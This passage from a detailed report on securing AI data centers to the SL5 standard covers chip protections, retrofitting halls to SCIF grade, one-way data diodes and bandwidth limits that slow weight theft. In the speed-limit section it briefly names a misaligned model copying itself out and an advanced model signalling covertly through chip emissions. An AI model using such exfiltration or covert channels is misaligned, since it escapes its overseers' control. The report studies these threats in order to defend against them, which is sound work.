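Blackwell also relies on the server's CPU to keep other software out of the accelerator's memory and to check code. The SL5 draft calls for the accelerator to do both itself, so that a compromised CPU cannot get into the accelerator. Vera Rubin pairs its GPUs with NVIDIA's own CPU and extends the protection across both. The owner then has to trust one fewer chip maker, but probably still has to trust the CPU.

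NVIDIA claims to protect against "basic" physical attacks, including devices placed on memory connections, but excludes "sophisticated" ones. Thiergart and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that commercial products exclude physical attacks. But TEE.fail used such a device, so even the basic protection failed on the CPU side. For SL5, chip makers would have to add tamper protection to the computing cores and the memory, perhaps with circuits that erase sensitive data when somebody opens the chip.

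An attacker could also extract data step by step by combining operations that are each approved. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. Encryption and attestation do not stop it, because every operation is genuine. A chip could enforce an approved order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or a company could combine operations into larger programs and run only those it has checked for leaks. This takes more engineering work but needs no new chip, so a company could start on it late.

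Outsiders can check few of these protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper, describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary and hard to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it works before they could test it. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

Companies probably need to agree on new security features with chip makers now to have them in chips by 2028 or 2029, the SL5 Task Force's target. Few buyers have enough influence to secure such an agreement alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

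### What the owner can replace later

A company that misses the chance to improve security in one generation of chips can ask for it in the next, but power equipment stays in use much longer. The lifetimes below are rough engineering estimates, except for the accelerators'.

| Equipment | Usual life | Replacing it early | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and servers | 3–6 years | Expensive but routine | Theft of weights or keys, sabotaged training |
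| Cooling controllers | 10–15 years | Usually possible | Overheating |
| Battery cells and inverters | 10–15 years | Possible in blocks | Power cuts, fire |
| Large transformers | 30 years or more | A wait of up to five years | Power cuts |

An owner with limited time and money for checking equipment would do well to focus on chips to prevent data theft, and on electrical and mechanical equipment to prevent sabotage. A power transformer that has been tampered with cannot read a model's weights, but its failure could stop a training run for months if the owner has no spare.

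Much of the risk in plant comes from its electronics, which are easier to replace than the rest. A transformer is mostly steel, copper and oil, with a small monitoring unit attached. If the purchase contract requires a unit that the owner can remove, or one from another supplier, the owner can change a suspect unit in an afternoon. If the monitoring is built in and the maker controls the software, the owner may have to keep using a suspect unit or wait years for another transformer. The developer has to settle this when ordering the transformer, usually during design.

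Battery systems need particular care. If an owner installs one to hide the changes in power draw during a training run, its control unit has to measure those changes continuously. If the maker has a remote connection to the unit, the system could send the maker those measurements. The owner can avoid this by keeping the control unit off outside networks and having its own staff install updates, but should settle these terms before buying, because some makers may not honor the warranty without remote access.

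## What upgrading a fast-built facility would take

Commercial developers settle most of these questions in a hurry, and few consider foreign spies when they do. An owner who later wants the security of a classified site has to work with the existing walls, floors and contracts. The closest available comparison for such an upgrade is the US government's attempt in 2025 to bring its own older secure rooms up to standard.

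### Build times and costs

At Abilene, each data hall takes about ten months from the start of work until it has power. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went faster in 2024 by converting a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis into a data center called Colossus. By its own account, it had the first 100,000 accelerators running in 122 days and added another 100,000 in 92 more days. The slab, walls and roof came with the factory, so nobody chose them to protect model weights. In 2025 Meta began housing some AI servers in large weatherproof tents, which go up faster than buildings.

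OpenAI and its partners put their Stargate program at $500 billion for ten gigawatts, or $50 billion a gigawatt including chips. Without the chips, a site costs far less. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, with a budget of about $27 billion for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. If that covers two gigawatts, the cost is $13.5 billion a gigawatt, close to the $15 billion that Lee and Greenbaum assume. Adding the roughly $27 billion a gigawatt they assume for servers brings their total to $42 billion.

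Servers therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the money, and they lose their value within a few years. If a gigawatt of delivered servers waits one month for its building, they lose about $450 million in value. A developer who knows this will resist anything that might delay the building, including a security review.

### What a fast schedule leaves undecided

Developers save months by overlapping design and construction, with crews pouring foundations while engineers are still working out the power and cooling. The slab may be finished before anyone knows how many pipes will cross the walls. The SCIF rules require the security plan and the design to be approved before construction starts.

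Operators also save time by designing one hall and repeating it, because suppliers and crews know the design by the second copy. Adding a radio shield would change the floor, the wall joints and every pipe entry, so engineers would have to redo much of the design. If the standard hall doesn't have enough room for power filters, the copies won't either.

Many AI companies lease their buildings, and a developer may build the shell before it has a tenant. Even a tenant that signs early may not commit for long. Meta's first lease on Hyperion runs for four years, with options to extend. Such a tenant has little reason to pay for a steel floor that would last for decades, and a landlord has little reason to install one that few other tenants want.

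In a hall built this way, probably nobody has decided:

- whether a shield could go under the racks without touching the building's ground
- where the interlocked doors and the power filters would stand
- whether cooling pumps belong inside the hall or outside it
- which crews need supervision, and who photographs the steel before each pour
- whether the makers of power equipment may keep remote access to it.

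Most public warnings about fast construction concern other risks. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarizes ten risks listed by the firm Lava Labs. The five most severe are tampered firmware, weak network isolation, poor separation between customers, exposed management controllers and compromised suppliers. Lava Labs adds that a shortage of GPUs pushes some new sites toward less suitable processors with weaker isolation. One of the ten risks concerns the systems that control the building, and none concerns its walls, floor or emissions. An owner can address most of the ten by replacing servers and software, so the list is a reason to take more care but does not show that a fast-built shell cannot be fixed.

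Leaving questions about the building's security open can make business sense. Customers who rent computing by the hour can't see whether the walls contain foil shielding, some of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and the hall may never hold model weights valuable enough for a state to try to steal.

Owners pay for secure walls when their customers insist on them. Bisnow's property-trade article *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* describes a Northern Virginia landlord who specializes in space for defense contractors and has no vacancies. Those tenants lose their government work if they lack accredited rooms. AI companies face no such rule, so landlords see no comparable demand from them.

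### The US attempt to upgrade old SCIFs

In January 2025 the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center sent US agencies a memo on the condition of their SCIFs. Tessa Dutko, a policy officer at the Center, explained the memo that May to an advisory committee of officials and defense contractors (NISPPAC 2025). At least half of the SCIFs in use predated ICD 705, and the director had concluded that they could not protect secrets against current threats unless they were brought up to current standards. The agencies agreed to have a compliance plan for every substandard SCIF by the end of 2025 and to finish the work by the end of 2028.

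Accounts conflict on which rules the SCIFs had to meet. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, described a new version of ICD 705 that made radio shielding mandatory. They called it the largest change to SCIF standards since 2010. Bisnow dated the new rules to March 2025, and DAVIS Construction put the shielding requirement at 40 dB or more from 10 kHz to 10 GHz.

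The official record does not support them. Dutko described the memo as enforcing existing standards and said that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center was still revising all 14 chapters of the Tech Spec. NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025), the official minutes, also describes the revision as planned. In March 2026 a contractors' representative told the committee that a revised ICS 705-1 was still forthcoming (NISPPAC, 2026). On May 4, 2026, the Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Cushman & Wakefield reported afterward that version 1.5.1, issued in July 2021, was still in force.

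No new shielding standard for all US SCIFs had taken effect by then. The lawyers and builders probably mistook drafts, or the demands of individual agencies, for a finished rule. The Navy, however, made radio countermeasures mandatory in all its new SCIFs with a directive of January 30, 2023 (NAVFAC, 2024). Adamo Security reports that a second Navy message, in July 2023, extended the requirement to any SCIF under renovation. Elsewhere, a TEMPEST specialist still decides case by case whether a SCIF needs countermeasures.

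The withdrawal did not exempt old SCIFs from future rules. According to Cushman & Wakefield, the Center has said that currently accredited rooms will not be exempt from the next version of the rules, and individual agencies now decide how quickly to upgrade. Confusion about the requirements persists. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a July article by a Honeywell security manager, still gives the 2028 deadline without mentioning that the plans were no longer required.

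### What the drafts would change

One of the drafts Dutko described, ICS 705-05, covers data centers that cloud companies run for intelligence agencies. The companies told the agencies that parts of it would be a major challenge, and asked for more freedom to agree on alternatives with their accrediting officials. Dutko said the agencies were considering how to accommodate the request before the standard was signed.

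Other drafts would tighten security rules for construction in the United States. Contractors could no longer use permanent residents, only citizens, and accrediting officials could send construction surveillance technicians to domestic sites, as they already do abroad. The agencies would also use instruments, instead of an informal listening check, to test whether someone outside can hear a conversation.

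Dutko expected most of the package by the end of 2025, but it was late. An AI company that built a Red Zone to version 1.5.1 this year might therefore have to alter it once the data center standard appears. If the company waited for the standard instead, it would keep building ordinary halls in the meantime.

### What the comparison supports

Stolley and colleagues assumed that shielding would be compulsory. They expected many SCIFs, and perhaps most, to need a complete rebuild, because the shielding has to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors. They also said that a retrofit might cost more than a rebuild, and that tenants could not stay in a SCIF during the work.

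The first prediction is plausible for an office, where a crew would have to open the drywall to put foil behind it. But rebuilding a SCIF usually means stripping some rooms in an office building and leaving the rest as it was. Bisnow reports that most modern office buildings can support the necessary hardening, though Stolley and colleagues warn that some older ones may not be strong enough.

They gave no figures for the second prediction, but it makes sense, because a retrofit crew has to demolish finished work before fitting new work around what remains. They were advising landlords and tenants on leases, so they had reason to emphasize the expensive cases.

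The third prediction is too broad, because SCIF rules allow renovation behind barriers while people keep working. The barriers help when the crew is working in one part of a room, but a crew that has to cover every surface leaves the occupants no space to work.

The comparison makes an AI hall look easier to upgrade than it is in several ways:

- The SCIF shield would have been weaker, at 40 dB instead of the 100 dB that Thiergart and colleagues want for Weight Enclave racks. By the slot rule, a gap in a 40 dB shield can be a thousand times as long.
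- Offices can move their plumbing. Bisnow reports that designers are pushing kitchens and bathrooms out of the secure area to get rid of the pipes. A data hall can't do without its pipes, because they carry the cooling water.
- Office workers can go somewhere else. Stolley and colleagues suggest portable or temporary SCIFs during the work. A hall that uses 100 megawatts needs another 100 megawatts somewhere to keep its work going.

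A data hall is easier to upgrade than an office SCIF in one respect, because its owner empties the racks every few years anyway, while a SCIF may go decades without a comparable break.

### Delays and objections during the program

The upgrade program ran into trouble before any demolition was required. In November 2024, Kathy Andrews of Northrop Grumman complained that the government had no common policy on TEMPEST and perhaps too few specialists to apply one (NISPPAC, 2024). Six months later, with the compliance plans under way, she reported that agencies were not responding to the plans companies had submitted. Officials had visited some sites without sharing the results, and companies needed those results before they could ask their boards for money.

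She asked the government to accept tests by qualified specialists whom the companies hired themselves. The CIA replied that it did no such testing and preferred that companies not pay for it. It said it accredited rooms that followed its construction standards. Stolley and colleagues expected supply delays for vault doors, special seals and foil. If several AI companies shielded their halls in the same year, they would compete with each other and with the defense industry for the same specialists and suppliers.

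In *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, Spangler and Adler, two veterans of US intelligence security, wrote that ICD 705 asks officials to weigh the threat to each site but that agencies had turned it into a checklist. They estimated that the upgrades could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions, and argued that a checklist was as likely to under-protect one site as to over-protect another. In March 2026 the contractors' representative made a similar complaint about a new TEMPEST assessment tool, which he said was increasingly rating almost everything as high risk.

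This objection also applies to AI data centers, and it is a reason to be selective about which ones to secure. The Security Industry Association reports that contractors spent much of 2025 deciding which of their secure rooms were worth upgrading. An AI company could likewise decide which halls are worth securing, and would save money by deciding before construction.

Withdrawing the plans also benefited companies that had done nothing. A contractor that rebuilt a SCIF in 2025 to meet the 2028 deadline paid for work that a slower competitor could postpone. Cushman & Wakefield argues that in earlier cycles slower companies later faced tighter schedules and fewer options. The firm has an interest in this argument because it earns money when clients build, but Stolley and colleagues also warned of inflated costs for SCIF materials and labor. A developer could reasonably conclude that government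 deadlines for secure construction are not firm.

### What secure space costs

Public cost figures for SCIFs are scarce. Bisnow reports that construction often costs more than $500 per square foot, and a Honeywell author writing for the Security Industry Association puts the cost at several times that of ordinary office space. Neither source breaks down its figure or gives a separate price for a retrofit.

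At $500 per square foot, a billion dollars would pay to rebuild two million square feet, or 400 rooms of 5,000 square feet each. Spangler and Adler's estimate is therefore believable if agencies wanted to rebuild even a few hundred rooms.

The 100-by-30-meter hall from the earlier examples has about 32,000 square feet of floor, so building it as a SCIF at the same price per square foot would cost about $16 million. At $15 million a megawatt, the hall costs about $975 million before any servers go in, because power and cooling equipment make each square foot expensive. By this estimate, SCIF-grade construction would add less than 2%.

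The comparison is rough because office SCIFs include carpets and ceilings that a data hall doesn't need, but don't include a welded floor or filters for 65 megawatts. Even at four times the price, the added cost would be under 7%.

### A closed 100-megawatt hall

The larger cost of upgrading a running hall comes from closing it. The calculation below spreads the money invested in the hall over its service life, then counts the months the hall is idle.

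idle cost per month = (building cost ÷ building life) + (server cost ÷ server life), with lives in months

By Lee and Greenbaum's figures, a 100-megawatt hall costs $1.5 billion and lasts about 20 years. Its 33,000 accelerators, with their servers, cost about $2.7 billion and last about five years. Spread over those lifetimes, the building costs about $6 million a month and the servers about $45 million, so each month the hall stands idle wastes roughly $51 million. If the servers lasted only three years, an idle month would waste about $81 million.

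When chips are scarce, this understates the loss, because the owner also goes without the work the accelerators would have done. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, they would earn about $73 million a month.

A hall of this size needs about 50,000 square feet at the same density as the earlier hall, or $25 million at Bisnow's price. The table doubles that to $50 million to allow for a stronger shield and larger filters, then doubles it again to $100 million for a retrofit, to cover demolition and rehanging the pipes and busbars. It assumes a retrofit closes the hall for six months. Abilene's crews build and power a whole hall in about ten months, so if the closure were much longer, building a new hall would be quicker.

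| | Construction | Idle capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in, no delay | $50 million | None | $50 million |
| Built in, opens two months late, servers not yet delivered | $50 million | $13 million | $63 million |
| Built in, opens two months late, servers waiting in a warehouse | $50 million | $102 million | $152 million |
| Retrofit while the servers stand idle for six months | $100 million | $306 million | $406 million |
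| Retrofit between two generations of chips, hall empty for six months | $100 million | $38 million | $138 million |

Building the protection in costs about an eighth as much as an emergency retrofit. An owner who thinks the chance of ever needing it is below 12% would save money on average by leaving it out and retrofitting only if needed. If the retrofit can wait until the next change of chips, it costs much less, and the threshold rises to 36%.

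The table also shows why developers worry so much about delay. If adding the shield would leave delivered servers idle for two months, building it in costs slightly more than a retrofit between chip generations. An owner who orders the shield early enough to avoid that delay saves about $100 million.

These thresholds leave out the cost of a theft. They also assume that the owner can choose when to close the hall, but the threat may arrive in the second year of a five-year chip generation. The owner would then have to pay for an emergency retrofit, move the work or accept the risk.

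A company with ten such halls would spend $500 million to build protection into all of them, or $406 million to retrofit one in an emergency. Waiting is slightly cheaper if the company doesn't know which hall will need protection, but if it decides in advance which one will hold its best models, it can build protection into that hall for $50 million.

### When each protection stops being cheap

| Protection | Last stage at which it is cheap | What gets in the way later |
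|---|---|---|
| Distance from the public, suitable neighbors | Site choice | Other people's property |
| Sole use of the building, right to search shared areas | Signing the lease | Consent of the landlord and other tenants |
| A building large enough for the whole Weight Enclave | Design | The size of the shell |
| Pumps and power equipment outside the Red Zone | Design | Main pipes and feeders |
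| Space for vestibules, filters and separate plant | Design | Rooms already in use |
| Traceable transformers, switchgear and batteries | Ordering | Long waits for replacements |
| Batteries to smooth the power draw | Ordering | Space, and the same waits |
| Supervised crews, photographs of hidden work | Before the first crew arrives | Nobody can recreate the record |
| Conduits for protected cable routes | While the trenches are open | Buried services |
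| Shield under the floor | Between the slab and the racks | Racks, coolant pipes, ground connections |
| Shield on the walls and ceiling | Before pipes and busbars go up | Everything that hangs or passes through |
| Stronger walls, barred ducts | Fit-out | Dust and strangers in a running hall |
| Shielded doors and vestibules | Fit-out | Closing each entrance in turn |
| Power filters | Fit-out | Switching off each feeder |
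| Shielded racks | Each change of chips | Aisle width, floor strength, the rack maker |
| Security circuits in accelerators | Before each chip's tapeout | Waiting for the next generation |
| Server inspection and tamper seals | Before each delivery | Servers already in use |
| Firmware checks, isolated networks | Any time, within the limits of the chips | Reconfiguring live systems |
| Guards, cameras, vetting, two-person rule | Any time | Hiring |

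A developer decides on the measures in the first seven rows before any concrete sets, and several of them require only some drawings or a contract clause. The measures in the last five rows can be added throughout the building's life or when a new generation of chips arrives. Most of Lava Labs' severe risks fall in those five rows. Fast construction does the most damage to the protections in the middle rows, because crews may go from bare slab to full racks within a few months.

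### What "cannot" means

A fast-built facility can, in principle, be raised to classified-grade standards. When officials found that half of their SCIFs fell short of ICD 705, they gave the agencies nearly four years to bring them up to it, so they evidently thought it was possible. The Department of Homeland Security had already told NISPPAC in 2024 that all 204 of its SCIFs complied. These examples did not involve a hall full of liquid-cooled servers, but nothing in the SCIF rules requires a building to have been secure from the start.

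With enough money and a long enough closure, an owner can add almost any physical protection on the list. There are a few exceptions. Nobody can add a circuit to an existing chip, and a company can't force a neighbor to sell. A fabric tent will never meet the rule for a wall, although its owner can move the servers out of it. A converted factory may even have an advantage if its roof is high enough to fit a shielded room underneath.

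Whether an upgrade is affordable depends on who pays. An emergency retrofit at $406 million costs about a tenth as much as the hall and its servers. A leading AI company that fears a billion-dollar operation against its weights could pay that for one hall, but a landlord whose tenant may leave in four years could not. A growing company could instead add the same protection to its next hall for about $50 million, so a retrofit makes sense mainly when it can't wait for that hall.

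Time is a firmer limit, because the SL5 Task Force's target for switching to SL5 is six months. If a company needs three months to design the shield and obtain its doors and filters, six months of closure and a month of tests, it would finish after ten months, provided suppliers deliver on time. Building a new hall at Abilene's pace also takes about ten months, so a company that starts with only ordinary halls would miss the target either way.

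Official approval would take longer still. Stolley and colleagues estimate that SCIF accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, and the contractors' representative gave the committee the same range in March 2026. The SL5 draft avoids that wait by letting companies approve their own facilities. Since January 2026, US contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas for ordinary classified material under a government procedure, which is a partial precedent, but the government has not extended this to SCIFs.

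The remaining obstacle, which money and time do not remove, is verifying that nobody hid a device in the hall during construction. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody did, and that a careful search would find the device half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 1%. As the Moscow embassy showed, a determined builder can also make the search much less effective. US rules for domestic SCIFs still accept existing walls, whoever built them, so a fast-built hall could be accredited while its owner remained unsure whether the slab contained a device.

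## Purpose-built secure facilities and designs that allow a later upgrade

A company that doesn't want to depend on retrofitting a running data hall has three alternatives. It can put its most valuable models in a separate building designed to protect them. It can protect a small part of an ordinary data center and limit how much data leaves that part. Or it can build an ordinary hall designed to allow a quick upgrade later.

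### A building that only runs finished models

Running a trained model is a simpler job than training one. The software can stay the same for months, the weights only have to go in, and a few racks may be enough. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, sets out a strategy for buildings that do only this job and meet SL5 from the start. The design relies on three techniques:

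- Partitioning divides the system into parts that can exchange data only over a few defined paths. The part that receives questions, for example, doesn't need any way to read the weights.
- Data diodes are links that carry data in one direction. On optical fiber, one end has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver. A diode that carries questions in cannot carry weights out, whatever software an attacker has installed.
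- Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a design has a stated property, such as never passing a certain kind of message from one part to another. RAND wants them for the most critical components, and wants each component to have as few features as possible.

Data diodes are a well-established technology. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) is about making them from ordinary parts and cites a 1988 paper on networks built with them.

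Answers still need an outbound link, and a compromised system could hide pieces of the weights in them. A slow link makes stealing the full weights this way impractical, even though a diode alone would not. Suppose an emergency-response service answers 1,000 questions an hour with 1,000 tokens each. At four bytes a token, that is four megabytes an hour, or about 9 kilobits a second. The receiver can't request lost data over a one-way link, so the sender has to add redundant data, and a link of 20 kilobits a second leaves room for that. Sending a one-terabyte model over that link would take nearly 13 years.

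RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make such buildings unsuitable for general use, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says companies and agencies can construct the buildings today with proven technology, and urges them to start on detailed designs and prototypes.

A small facility of this kind would not cost much by the industry's standards. Twelve of the newest racks hold 864 accelerators and draw about 2.6 megawatts. At Lee and Greenbaum's prices, the building and its plant would cost about $39 million and the servers about $70 million. If security doubled the cost of the building and plant, the total would be under $150 million. The first facility would also need custom engineering, which could add a great deal to that total.

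*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that existing chips are not good enough and proposes an accelerator that can only run models and has no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights. It also calls for tamper resistance beyond FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment, because that standard was not designed to resist state attackers. Leading firms estimate that developing this hardware will take 18 months to four years. A company that started now would have it between mid-2028 and late 2030, so it might miss the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Existing technology may still be enough, as RAND claims, if guards and restricted access keep attackers away from the chips, but the owner then has to trust the few people who can reach them.

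A bigger weakness is that the building protects only its own copy of the model. The data center that trained the model has another copy, and if the company also sells access to the model, the data halls that serve its customers have copies too. A spy would go after the copy that is easiest to steal, so the building protects the weights only if every other copy has similar protection. It would still protect the users' questions and keep the service running during an attack, which may be what an emergency agency cares about most.

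### Choosing what to give up

Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young reached similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) using System-Theoretic Process Analysis. This safety-engineering method looks for accidents caused by poor control of a process as well as by broken parts. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent and listed the steps in a generic data center. Then they cut every step and feature they could do without, defined how the remaining controls should behave, and repeated the exercise.

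The table lists their five decisions, with the likely benefit and price of each.

| Topic | Decision | Likely benefit | Likely price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerates delays and interruptions | No pressure to skip checks during a breakdown | Users wait |
| Software and network | Fixed software, no networking | No remote login or malicious updates | Staff have to deliver each new model by hand |
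| Design | Custom, for one purpose | Fewer unused features to attack | More engineering |
| Materials | Restricted deliveries | Fewer chances to bring in altered parts | Slower repairs |
| People | As few on site as possible | Fewer insiders and escorts | Broken machines may stay broken |

The price in the last row can be estimated by assuming that 5% of the accelerators fail each year and nobody replaces them. About 77% would still work after five years, so the owner would have to buy 29% more at the start to end with full capacity. That would add about $20 million to the 12-rack facility, which might be cheaper than vetting and escorting repair crews for five years.

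Comer and Young concluded that the usual approach, which they call "general purpose + controls," has "limited upside." If they are right, even a perfectly retrofitted ordinary AI hall would be less secure than a building designed for one job. This is plausible because every feature the owner keeps needs its own defense. But their slides describe a design exercise, and nobody has yet built both kinds of facility and tested them against attack.

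Thiergart and colleagues follow the approach that Comer and Young criticize, adding controls to a data center that can train, test and run models. They have a different customer in mind, a company close to automating its own research, which changes its code constantly and would have little use for a building with fixed software. In 2025, Thiergart asked whether companies could continue to run models for users at all under SL5. RAND says they can, for users who will accept the restrictions.

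### A small core with a narrow exit

Thiergart and colleagues put the strictest protection around the Weight Enclaves. Training, fine-tuning, running the models and studying their inner workings all need direct access to the weights, so they take place inside the enclaves. Everything else stays in the wider SL5 Network. Programmers may not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters. Experiments designed by a protected model run outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges.

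Data can leave an enclave only through hardware that limits the speed. One way to build such a limit would be a serial connection that cannot physically run any faster. The limit doesn't depend on spotting the thief, so it works even when every alarm has failed. The time needed to steal a model is:

time in seconds = model size in bits ÷ outbound speed in bits per second

At one megabit (a million bits) per second, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to leave.

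| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Text that can leave legitimately, at 4 bytes a token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 3,000 tokens a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 31,000 tokens a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 310,000 tokens a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3.1 million tokens a second |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 31 million tokens a second |

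These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. A thief who used only a tenth of it, to avoid attention, would need ten times as long. But a thief could also shrink the file first. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the file, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the 93 days to about 46. The owner should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy still worth stealing.

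The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists this among its open questions. A low limit conflicts with the amount of work the model has to do. If the 21,600 accelerators in the hall from earlier examples all ran research agents, and each produced 200 tokens a second, sending out all that text would take about 140 megabits a second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in 16 hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a company would otherwise need different controls.

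They suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or summarize results before they leave. It can also strip out the model's intermediate reasoning, which is often longer than the answer. If nine-tenths of the text in the example were reasoning, the hall would need only 14 megabits a second, and a theft would take nearly a week. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out.

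The SL5 Network has no outside connections, so customers on the internet could not use the enclave. A company would have to serve them with less sensitive models from other data centers.

### What the limit protects in an ordinary building

A speed limit works the same way in an unshielded hall as in a secure facility, so it gives the hall's owner some protection against state hackers. But it does not protect against several other routes of attack.

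| Threat | Effect of a 1-megabit limit |
|---|---|
| Hacker or malicious software sends out the weights | Takes months |
| A misaligned model tries to copy itself out | Takes months |
| Insider copies the weights over the network | Takes months |
| Insider carries out a drive | None |
| Theft of a 32-byte encryption key | None, since the key leaves in less than a millisecond |
| Theft of a research idea | None, since a few pages leave in under a second |
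| Sabotage | None |

Research ideas are the hardest of these to protect. Thiergart points out that a valuable idea may take only a couple of lines of code. RAND's report on algorithmic insights lists 44 ways to steal them and defines a separate scale of five security levels for protecting them. A company that mainly fears losing its methods would gain little from the speed limit.

Radio emissions also bypass the limit, but they are a slow way to steal a large file. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model could vary a chip's emissions on purpose to send secret messages. At 1,000 bits a second, sending a terabyte would take about 250 years, while sending an encryption key would take a quarter of a second. An unshielded hall with a good speed limit therefore protects the weights much better than the keys, and the owner could move the keys to a small shielded room.

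This partial protection would not count as SL5, because the draft still requires a Red Zone and shielded racks.

The limit itself is probably the easiest SL5 measure to add to a running hall. Closing every other outside connection is harder, because management controllers, pump controls, alarm systems and suppliers' maintenance links may each have their own, and one forgotten cable would make the limit useless. Links between halls cause more trouble. An enclave has to fit inside one facility, so if accelerators in one building exchange data with switches in another, the owner has to move the switches or redesign the network.

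### Training across several sites

Some companies want to train a model in several data centers at once because no single site has enough power. The sites must exchange updates to the weights, and a full set of updates is roughly as large as the model. If a training cycle takes one second, sending a terabyte in each cycle requires 8 trillion bits per second, 8 million times the speed of a one-megabit-per-second link.

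Thiergart and colleagues propose using encrypted drives for such large transfers. In one example, which they call speculative, sites train separately by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and exchange updates by drive once a day.

A van that carries 1,000 terabytes on drives once a day moves as much data as a link of 93 gigabits a second. The problem is the delay, since at one cycle a second the sites would go through 86,400 cycles between exchanges. Their copies of the model would drift apart in that time, and combining them could undo much of the progress. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be impossible under this rule, and ask for better ideas.

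They might relax the rule if long-distance links could be made safe, but recent events make this less likely. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The agency also said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An owner can replace an encryption device in a day but can't take back traffic that a spy has already recorded. A low speed limit reduces how much traffic a spy can record.

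Unless the rule changes, a company that wants to train its best model in an enclave needs enough power at a single site.

### Building an ordinary hall for a later upgrade

An owner who isn't sure of needing SL5 can pay now for the parts that would be hardest to add and leave the rest. For a typical hall, the plan might include:

- a spare plot beside the building, with power, water and fiber already brought to its edge
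- a shielded floor, laid before the racks arrive
- clear space along the walls and under the roof for the rest of the shield, and an empty room for power filters
- pumps and electrical equipment in a separate gallery
- a supervised crew for the hall itself, and photographs of hidden work.

The calculation below uses the same 100-megawatt hall as the retrofit estimates, in which an emergency upgrade cost $406 million and full protection during construction cost $50 million. It assumes that preparing the hall for a later upgrade costs $15 million, and that finishing the upgrade costs $50 million and closes the hall for two months, with idle equipment costing $51 million a month.

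| Strategy | Cost now | Further cost if the owner suddenly needs SL5 protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hall | None | $406 million |
| Hall prepared for an upgrade | $15 million | $152 million |
| Full protection built in | $50 million | None |

On average, the prepared hall is the cheapest choice if the chance of needing the upgrade is between about 6% and 23%. Below that range an ordinary hall is cheaper, and above it full protection is. The range depends heavily on how long the hall must close for the upgrade. If the closure lasted four months instead of two, the range would narrow to between 10% and 14%, and most owners would do better with either an ordinary hall or full protection.

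Preparations for a later upgrade can also go wrong. The Security Industry Association (SIA, 2025) reported that designers often reuse specifications from other industries or older data centers. The results included conduits and equipment rooms in the wrong places, which owners had to rebuild at high cost. Space reserved for a shield is no use if the shield eventually installed is ten centimeters too thick for it. Because the SL5 Standard is still changing, an owner should reserve generous height, floor strength and wall space, and avoid committing to a particular product.

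Spare power and cooling may matter as much as spare land. The Department of Energy's *CX-034617* (September 2025) described a new standalone building for a classified data center project at a government site that already did secret work. The site needed the building because its existing data centers did not have enough electricity, cooling or space for expected growth.

Modular construction makes the spare plot more useful. ASHRAE's *Integrated design principles*, engineering guidance on power and cooling, describes how modules made off site shorten schedules and let owners expand as needed. An owner who builds this way could make the next module the secure one without altering the halls already running. Adding that module would still take most of a year at the pace of current projects.

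### Activating SL5 within six months

The SL5 Task Force aims for companies to be able to switch to SL5 in six months, since it does not expect them to run at that level all the time. The Institute for Security and Technology earlier gave a range of three to six months. The institute thinks that on the default path, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research.

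Six months is enough time to change settings, move models and finish a prepared building. A company would need the following in place before making the decision.

| Needed beforehand | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|
| Accelerators with the required security circuits | Chip makers need years to develop them |
| A hall with a shielded floor and reserved space | Racks would stand in the way |
| Records of supervised construction | Nobody can recreate them |
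| Doors, filters and encryption devices in storage | Suppliers may have long queues |
| Vetted staff | Checks and interviews take months |
| Tested and signed software | Existing programs may not run under the rules |
| Secure offices for researchers | Each office needs its own building work |

In each Red Zone, the two-person rule alone requires 336 hours of work a week from the most thoroughly vetted staff. That is more than eight full-time jobs, or about eleven once holidays and training are included. A company with five Red Zones would need more than 50 such people, not counting escorts for repair crews. Vetting them may also raise legal problems. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they have in mind.

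The offices are on the list because researchers are unlikely to move to the data center. Thiergart said in 2025 that it would be extremely hard to get all the leading engineers to move to the desert. She also thought that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce productivity too much. A company could estimate the loss by having one team work under the enclave's rules for a few weeks, long before it needs those rules.

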